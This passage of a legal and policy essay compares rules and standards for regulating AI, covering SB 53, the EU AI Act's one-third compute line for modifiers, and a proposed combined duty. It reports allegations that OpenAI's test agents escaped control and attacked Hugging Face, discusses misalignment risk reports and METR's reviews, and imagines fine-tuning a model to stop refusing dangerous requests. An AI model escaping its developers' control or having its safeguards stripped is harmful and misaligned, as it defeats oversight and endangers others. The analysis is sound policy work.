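Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that regulators of the most advanced AI should begin with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and write more rules as knowledge grows. They reason that the risks are poorly understood and keep changing, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are better placed than regulators to invent better ones. A detailed rule written now might lock in a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. By the same reasoning, regulators can write a rule where the subject is already well understood, and a deadline for reporting incidents is a good candidate.

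The proposal depends on regulators who can tell a good safety practice from a bad one, so Schuett and colleagues also want governments to hire experts urgently. Without those experts, a developer could interpret a principle in its own favour and nobody would object.

Colorado and New York dropped their principles before any regulator or court had applied them, so nobody learned from experience what "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk" would have required. Brookings describes California's SB 53 as starting with transparency to build evidence for later regulation. The law relies on published frameworks and incident reports to provide the knowledge that Schuett and colleagues expected from supervision. That seems sensible if the reports are informative, but companies write them, and a regulator who only reads them learns less than one who can ask questions.

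The EU has tried to combine a balancing test with specific rules for high-risk AI systems. Its requirements include reducing risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", and technical standards are supposed to translate phrases like that into procedures. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers postponed the requirements partly so that companies would have those standards first. The amending regulation was published on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The requirements will now apply from December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and from August 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

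### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, six months after Colorado repealed its duty of care, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two much older standards, the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance. Courts have long used public nuisance against things like polluting factories. The suit is over an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

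The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. No court has tested the complaint's allegations. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its experimental models could be dangerous and tested them without the safeguards it puts in its public products. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

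OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The suit illustrates what a standard can reach. A law that applied only when a company releases a model would miss this incident, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own research environment. Its drafters might never have imagined hundreds of test agents attacking another company, but nuisance law doesn't require lawmakers to have anticipated the specific conduct.

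As usual with a standard, though, OpenAI will learn what the law required of it in July 2026 only when a court decides, perhaps years later. Foreseeability is especially hard to judge afterwards, because the warning signs that mattered are easy to pick out once everyone knows what happened. The attorney general can argue that the 80 admitted incidents made the attack predictable, while OpenAI can argue that losing control during tests is common across the industry and that tests are meant to find such failures.

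The court orders California is seeking against OpenAI may matter more than the money. Attorney General Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as Smalley (2026) explains in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is very little for OpenAI, though a court could count differently and reach a far larger sum. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. A judge who agreed would have to decide what safe testing looks like, and would in effect be writing rules for one company.

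### Checking a claim that risk is low

A court can review events that have already happened, but a company's judgement that a disaster is unlikely is much harder to check.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes such judgements. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It supports the rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic would probably stop the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

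The independent evaluation group METR reviewed that argument in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing.

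The reviewers accepted the conclusion but doubted much of the reasoning. If a regulator had asked only whether the risk was low, both sides would have said yes. Their disagreement about the reasoning matters for the next model, because limited capability is the reason for low risk that is most likely to disappear.

Waiting doesn't settle such a dispute quickly either. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is seriously misaligned, and a 20% chance that its safeguards would then fail within a year. The risk of disaster that year is 1%. A reviewer who puts the two figures at 15% and 50% gets 7.5%. If the year passes quietly, the company had predicted that outcome with 99% confidence and the reviewer with 92.5%, so the quiet year is hardly evidence for either of them. (All four starting figures are invented.)

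METR had more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version, explaining that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement of Anthropic's judgement.

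### Triggers that companies set for themselves

Many developers have promised to take fixed precautions once a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is the best-known example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release if a model reaches "High" capability, and also during development if it reaches "Critical".

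These promises are written like bright-line rules, but someone has to determine whether a model has crossed the line. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. This approach is cautious, and it places a burden on the company each time.

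In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A bright-line rule such as a speed limit leaves much less room for this kind of disagreement.

Companies can also change their own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back models whenever it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, and made regular risk reports central to its policy. By August it had revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Schuett and colleagues would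 want some of these changes, since early thresholds were partly guesses and people have learned more. But the company that decides whether a threshold was badly drawn would also have to delay a product because of it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is fixing a mistake or avoiding a delay.

SB 53 makes it somewhat harder to break such promises quietly. A large developer must follow its own published framework or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and it must publish a justification for any material change. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report that a company ignored its own threshold. The state can enforce the rules a developer writes for itself, but the developer can still weaken them.

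OpenAI has meanwhile moved towards standards in its Model Spec, a public description of how the models themselves should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and minimising harm, and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. Some firm boundaries remain, as does human oversight. Within those limits, a model is supposed to work out what people want because, according to OpenAI, more capable models need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

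Kaplow's theory normally favours detailed rules when similar questions come up often, because rules save people from paying for expert advice on each one. AI models face similar questions millions of times a day, but a model that can apply a standard competently does so at almost no cost, so detailed rules save much less. Checking how well it applied the standard still takes a lot of work. Anyone can see whether a model broke a rule against giving instructions for making nerve gas, but to decide whether it struck the right balance between honesty and care in a conversation about someone's illness, a person has to read the conversation and make the same judgement again.

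## Which lessons from sampling apply to AI deployment duties

The history of sampling suggests five lessons for people who write AI duties. These lessons are about how people respond to legal tests, so they could apply to AI companies even though AI models have little in common with music samples.

### Five candidate lessons

Vague law can push people to buy permission as strongly as a fixed rule does. By 2003 American labels were clearing any sample a listener could recognise, although no appeals court had yet required it. European law is similarly unclear about when a company that fine-tunes somebody else's AI model, by training it further on new data, takes on the maker's legal duties. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, suggest that companies may want to "err on the side of caution" and assume that any significant fine-tuning triggers those duties. Cautious labels at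 least paid the owners of the records, whereas cautious AI companies spend their money on paperwork and tests, which protect the public only if the tests check for the right things.

A rule that covers every use, however small, eliminates small, harmless uses first. After 1991, brief horn hits and shouts nearly vanished from popular rap songs while loops survived, because only the loops were worth the price of a licence. A duty that applied to every change to an AI model would probably have a similar effect. A bank would pay to comply, but a school that wanted the model to follow its own reading scheme would give up. The lesson applies well to AI because it depends only on each use having a fixed cost.

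Economic forecasts in legal texts need checking. The Sixth Circuit expected the cost of replaying a riff to limit the price of sampling it, but this didn't happen for distinctive recordings. In its guidelines on AI models, the European Commission (2025) expected that few companies would at that time modify a model heavily enough to take on the duties of its maker. One well-known company seems to have done so within eight months, as explained below.

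Bright-line rules encourage people to switch to something just outside the rule. Musicians who couldn't license a recording re-recorded the music themselves, and Hacker and Holweg describe an even easier substitute in AI law. On their reading of the EU's AI Act, a firm that offers its staff a version of GPT-4 under the name "PromptCompany-GPT" takes on the maker's duties, because the name suggests that the firm helped develop it. Calling it "UnicornGPT" should avoid those duties. The new name serves the rule's purpose if that is to stop people trusting a model because it carries the name of a firm that had nothing to do with making it, but defeats the purpose if it is to make somebody test the model.

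The weakest of the five lessons is that nobody revisits a rule without a set date. The Sixth Circuit invited Congress to replace its sampling rule, and Congress never did. AI legislators have been much quicker. Colorado repealed its duty of care before it took effect, and the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. But those were prominent statutes with organised opponents, and the lesson may apply better to numbers in technical guidance that few voters have heard of. The Commission promised to review its guidelines "as soon as it becomes necessary", but set no date.

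### Where the comparison with sampling strains

When a rule wrongly forbids a harmless sample, the record label can correct the mistake by selling a licence. Most people harmed by AI can't sell permission. A company with a useful hiring tool can't buy permission from everyone who will ever apply for a job, so a rule that wrongly blocks the tool will keep blocking it. A rule that allows a harmful tool also goes uncorrected, because the applicants can't get together and pay the company to stop.

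The best reply is that sampling also affected people who couldn't bargain, such as the drummer Clyde Stubblefield, and that a regulator can bargain for the public by granting conditional exemptions. This offers a remedy but largely leaves the difference between sampling and AI deployment in place. It favours a rule with a formal exemption process over a bright line without one.

The Sixth Circuit also relied on the fact that samplers know what they are doing, but AI developers may cause harm they didn't foresee. Hacker and Holweg warn that even minimal fine-tuning can produce "emergent misalignment", in which a model's behaviour changes significantly and unexpectedly. A rule against causing such a change would be useless to a developer who can't predict it.

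Training, modifying and releasing a model are all deliberate acts, so a duty can attach to them, just as the licensing rule attaches to copying. But copying is what the owner of a recording objects to, whereas modifying a model is only a rough sign that it may have become dangerous. A fixed rule can therefore set when a developer must start checking, but a standard is needed to determine what the developer has to look for and how thoroughly.

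A wrongly permitted AI system might kill people, whereas a court that wrongly allows a sample deprives somebody of a royalty. When the possible harm is large, any test that courts apply only afterwards is a weaker deterrent, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 million has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company expects to lose only $500,000, so it has no financial reason to spend $2 million on a precaution that would remove the danger.

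High stakes justify a strict law, but either a rule or a standard can be strict. A rule written before anyone understands the danger may require the wrong precaution. Caution can also lead to deaths if it keeps a good diagnostic tool out of hospitals. The arithmetic does support deciding before release. Lawmakers can do that with a fixed rule or by having an official apply a standard to each system in advance. The second approach is slow, but the developer still knows what the law requires before acting.

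Samplers are also numerous and often poor, whereas only a few rich companies train the most advanced AI models. In Kaplow's theory, a rule is worth writing when many people need the answer it gives, so rules should suit sampling better than frontier AI. A regulator can discuss each new model with the few laboratories involved, which can afford lawyers.

The objection is that rich companies are also good at arguing, so a standard suits frontier developers only if the regulator has the experts that Schuett and colleagues want governments to hire. Far more companies merely use or adapt models, and many of them resemble the musician who can't afford a legal opinion. For these companies, AI deployment differs little from sampling, and the case for clear rules is strong.

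### The Commission's one-third line

Companies that modify other people's models are a good test case. Most make small, routine changes, but a few could undo precautions that cost the original maker millions. Lawmakers have to decide at what point a modifier should take on the maker's duties.

The AI Act recognises that someone may modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider and takes on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

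Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations

The threshold for modifiers is a third of that, or 10^25. Crossing it costs about $14 million at the chip prices assumed earlier for a frontier training run.

The Commission chose a fraction because a larger model takes more computing power to train on the same amount of text. A fixed number would therefore cover a modest change to a large model but miss a thorough reworking of a small one. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data. But if the original counts as posing systemic risk, as this one would at 3 × 10^25, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new version's risks.

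The guideline appears to still be current as of December 2026. It isn't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guideline. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

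The guidelines treat the one-third threshold as only an indication, and the real test is whether the change was significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computing power, though the same page adds that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. A small modifier who reads the FAQ will think the number settles the matter, but the guidelines leave it uncertain. Record labels turned vague sampling law into house rules in much the same way, but here the regulator has simplified its own standard.

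The measurement is also rough. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so an honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 operations could stand for a true figure of 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the line. Some makers also keep their training figures secret. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fallback, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25. For the invented model, a modification of 5 × 10^24 operations would fall below the line if the maker had published its figure but above it otherwise, so the maker's secrecy could change the modifier's duties.

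Splitting the work among companies creates another gap. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to track successive changes, because they might add up to a new model. Four rounds of training at 10% each would come to 40%, but if a different company did each round, it would be less clear who was responsible. Hacker and Holweg explain that the consultation draft partly addressed this by also covering a modifier whose work first took the combined total past 10^25 operations. This discouraged companies from dividing up a large training run. The Commission left that trigger out of the final test for modifiers.

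The forecast that few companies would cross the line also needs checking. Cursor, an American company that sells AI tools to programmers, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released for anyone to download. In March 2026 a Cursor employee said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from that base, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). If he was counting computing power, Cursor's own share was three times the original, or nine times the Commission's line. That would make Cursor a provider in the EU, though this is an inference and no regulator has made that finding. Cursor then built Composer 2.5 on the same base. One company doesn't refute the forecast, and the Commission did expect the number to grow, but it would be easy enough to count the companies over the line each year.

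### Three drafts and four modifiers

A lawmaker could write the duty in at least three ways. A modifier could take on the maker's duties after any change, after using more than a third of the original computing power, or after materially raising the risk of serious harm. Suppose four organisations modify the 200-billion-parameter model and offer their versions to others.

- A law firm trains it on five million tokens of the firm's letters, so that drafts come out in the house style. The computing costs about $8.
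- The owner of an internet forum trains it on about the same amount of text, chosen to make it stop refusing dangerous requests. That costs about $8 too.
- A language institute spends $17 million training it on ten trillion tokens of text in European languages. It becomes a much better translator, and tests find it no more dangerous than before.
- A security company spends $20 million making it far better at finding ways into other people's computers.

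The table shows the result under each draft. An error means that the duties apply to a modifier who added no risk, or do not apply to one who did.

| Modifier | Share of original compute | Added risk? | Any change | More than a third | Material rise in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | 0.00002% | No | Duties: error | No duties | No duties, once tested |
| Forum owner | 0.00002% | Yes | Duties | No duties: error | Duties, if somebody tests |
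| Language institute | 40% | No | Duties: error | Duties: error | No duties, once tested |
| Security company | 48% | Yes | Duties | Duties | Duties |

A duty triggered by any change covers every dangerous modifier who obeys the law, but it treats the law firm the same as the security company. It is the AI equivalent of the sampling rule "get a license or do not sample," and it would fall hardest on changes worth only a little more than they cost.

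The one-third threshold gives the wrong result in both cases, and the error in the forum owner's case is the serious one. Eight dollars of computing is less than a millionth of the threshold, so no plausible change to the fraction would cover it. Hacker and Holweg argue more generally that the size of a dataset doesn't show whether a change is safe. The language institute's case is more arguable. Its ten trillion tokens of new text may well include copyrighted work, so it is reasonable for the Commission to want modifiers on that scale to describe their data. The duty to assess systemic risk fits less well, and the institute would have trouble avoiding it. The usual way out under the Act is to show that a model isn't among the most capable, but this one inherited its capabilities from a model that is. Proving that the translation training did no harm wouldn't show that the model is less capable.

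A test of material risk gets all four right on paper. The difficulty lies in the qualifications in its column, since somebody has to do the testing. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) studied testing methods for the Commission's research centre. One approach is to compare the original and modified models directly, by their scores across a range of abilities or by their answers to the same questions. The other is to predict the difference from signs that are easier to measure, such as the amount of data or computing used in the change. They found no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one, and left the choice of threshold to policymakers. They also knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model, and doubted that one would arrive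 soon.

To compare the costs with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 organisations modify models in a year and 20 of them materially raise the risk. If any change triggers $5,000 of paperwork, the total is $50 million, nearly all of it spent by organisations that did nothing dangerous. If each has to pay $30,000 for a proper risk assessment, the total is $300 million. Hardly any organisations cross the one-third line, so it costs almost nothing but also misses most of the 20.

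The EU already uses a standard based on the effects of a change for high-risk AI systems such as hiring tools. Under that test, a modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper with input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives examples that are hard to classify. In one, an HR department lowers the score an applicant needs for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provides. This may change the risk to applicants even though the code and training data stay the same.

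His hospital example is more troubling. One AI system rates how risky surgery would be for a patient, and others use that rating to advise on anaesthetic and to decide when to raise the alarm after the operation. The vendor improves the first system with data on more patients, as foreseen in the original assessment, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the ratings now mean something slightly different, and the other systems may start making mistakes although nobody has changed them. A test applied to one modification at a time would not catch this problem.

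Lawyers disagree about how clear the existing tests are. Hacker and Holweg say that an HR department that runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if people check the results. They call this trigger clearly defined and easy to avoid. Schnurr considers staff who rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare skills, and finds it unclear whether that is enough. Many office workers will use AI in ways that fall between these two cases.

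### A combined duty

Each draft fails in different cases, so it makes sense to combine them. Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third line and adding "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier below the line would still become a provider if the review showed major risks. In principle, this would cover the forum owner. But modifiers would review their own changes, and those who want to avoid the duties have a reason not to look hard for risks.

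The draft below uses a comparison test instead, and adds a safe harbour and an expiry date. The figures are illustrative.

1. Trigger: a person who modifies someone else's general-purpose model and offers it to others takes on the maker's duties for the change in two situations. Either their training runs together used more than a third of the original training compute, or they set out to remove or weaken a safeguard that the maker listed in its documentation.
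2. Rebuttal: a modifier who crosses the compute line can submit test results showing no material rise in risk. Unless the regulator objects within 60 days, the modifier owes only a description of the changes and the new data.
3. Safe harbour: a modifier who meets neither trigger has no further duties if they run the regulator's published safety tests on the model before and after the change, find no result worse by more than a published margin, and keep the records for three years. The protection ends if they learn of a serious danger that the tests missed.
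4. Residual standard: a modifier outside the safe harbour takes on the maker's duties if they knew, or should have known, that the change materially raised the risk of serious harm.
5. Review date: the numbers and tests expire on January 1, 2029, unless the regulator renews them. Before it does, it must publish an estimate of how many harmless modifiers they caught and how many dangerous ones they missed.

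The law firm runs the tests, finds no difference and does nothing further. The forum owner meets the trigger by targeting the safeguards, regardless of the amount of compute. The language institute exceeds the compute threshold, but its test results release it from the risk duties. The security company also exceeds the threshold but has no such results, so the risk duties still apply to it.

The safe harbour matters most for modifiers who do damage by accident. A shop might train the model on its customer service chats and unknowingly make it more likely to answer dangerous questions. The comparison would show the drop, and the shop could then repair the model and test it again, or accept the duties. If the short test costs $500, running it on 10,000 modified models costs $5 million. If 200 of them then need a full assessment at $30,000 each, that adds $6 million, for a total of $11 million.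 Assessing all 10,000 in full would cost $300 million.

The EU already has something close to a safe harbour in its code of practice for makers of general-purpose models. The Commission calls signing the code a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance, and it focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign have to explain their own methods, for instance by comparing them point by point with the code, and may get more requests for information. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance, however, because only official technical standards will create a legal presumption of compliance, and the code is meant to serve until those exist. A guarantee would help a small modifier much more than a sympathetic regulator would, since the purpose of a safe harbour is to let it avoid paying for legal advice.

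### Objections to the combined draft

Tests can detect only the problems they are designed to detect. A modifier could keep adjusting a model until it passed without making it any safer, and published tests are the easiest to train for. It would help if the regulator kept some questions secret and ran them itself on a random selection of models, but a safe harbour always means forgiving some harm that the tests missed. In the draft, this is the trade-off for getting thousands of small modifiers to test at all. If the tests predicted real misuse poorly, the trade-off would not be worthwhile, and the regulator would have to rely more on the residual standard.

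The trigger also raises a problem of proof like the one in the "Vogue" case, in which the parties disagreed about what a producer had done in a studio 25 years earlier. Whether someone "set out" to weaken a safeguard depends on intention, and the forum owner will say he only wanted a more helpful assistant. The training data will often show otherwise, since text chosen to stop refusals doesn't look like ordinary customer chats. If the data doesn't settle the question, he still has to pass the comparison test or face the residual standard.

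Letting the maker list the safeguards gives it some power over its competitors, because it could list every minor feature so that almost any adaptation seemed to weaken something. Schnurr notes a related incentive in the rules for high-risk systems, where the original provider chooses how broadly to define its first assessment and so affects who has to pay for the next one. The regulator would need to approve the lists, which would add work for an office that may already be short of experts.

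Many changes involve no training, so a threshold based on training compute does not capture them. For example, a company can give a model documents to consult, or connect it to email and payment systems so that it acts by itself. Hacker and Holweg would leave most of these changes to ordinary liability law and the rules on high-risk systems. They would make the company a provider only where the consequences could be catastrophic, for example if the model drew on documents about nuclear safety. This approach is sensible for a model that looks things up, but less convincing for one that acts, because, as Schnurr points out, such a system might drift into high-risk work that nobody chose to give it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that existing definitions leave it unclear where a model ends and the surrounding system begins, so people may disagree about whether a change was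 to the model in the first place.

The modifiers who worry people most will ignore the law. An anonymous forum owner who downloads a model and posts an altered copy won't run the regulator's tests. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses placing duties on the original developer instead. That developer could be required to block fine-tuning that uses more than a set amount of computing power or would degrade safeguards, or to refuse access to people who have broken the rules before. These measures can work while customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, but not once anyone can download it. For downloadable models, the decision that matters is whether to publish them, and duties on modifiers can't make up for a wrong decision.

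At the review date, the regulator can count the harmless modifiers the rule caught, because they will complain, but it won't notice dangerous ones below the threshold until something goes wrong. Researchers who count music samples have the same difficulty with disguised samples. Testing a random selection of small modifications would give a usable estimate of how many are dangerous.

A bigger worry is that nothing will be ready by the date, as happened with the technical standards for the EU's high-risk systems. If the numbers simply lapsed, only the vague residual standard would remain, so companies that preferred vague law would have a reason to cause delay. Lawmakers could instead make the compute line drop from a third to a tenth if the regulator misses the date, so that the companies with the most lobbyists would want the review to finish on time.
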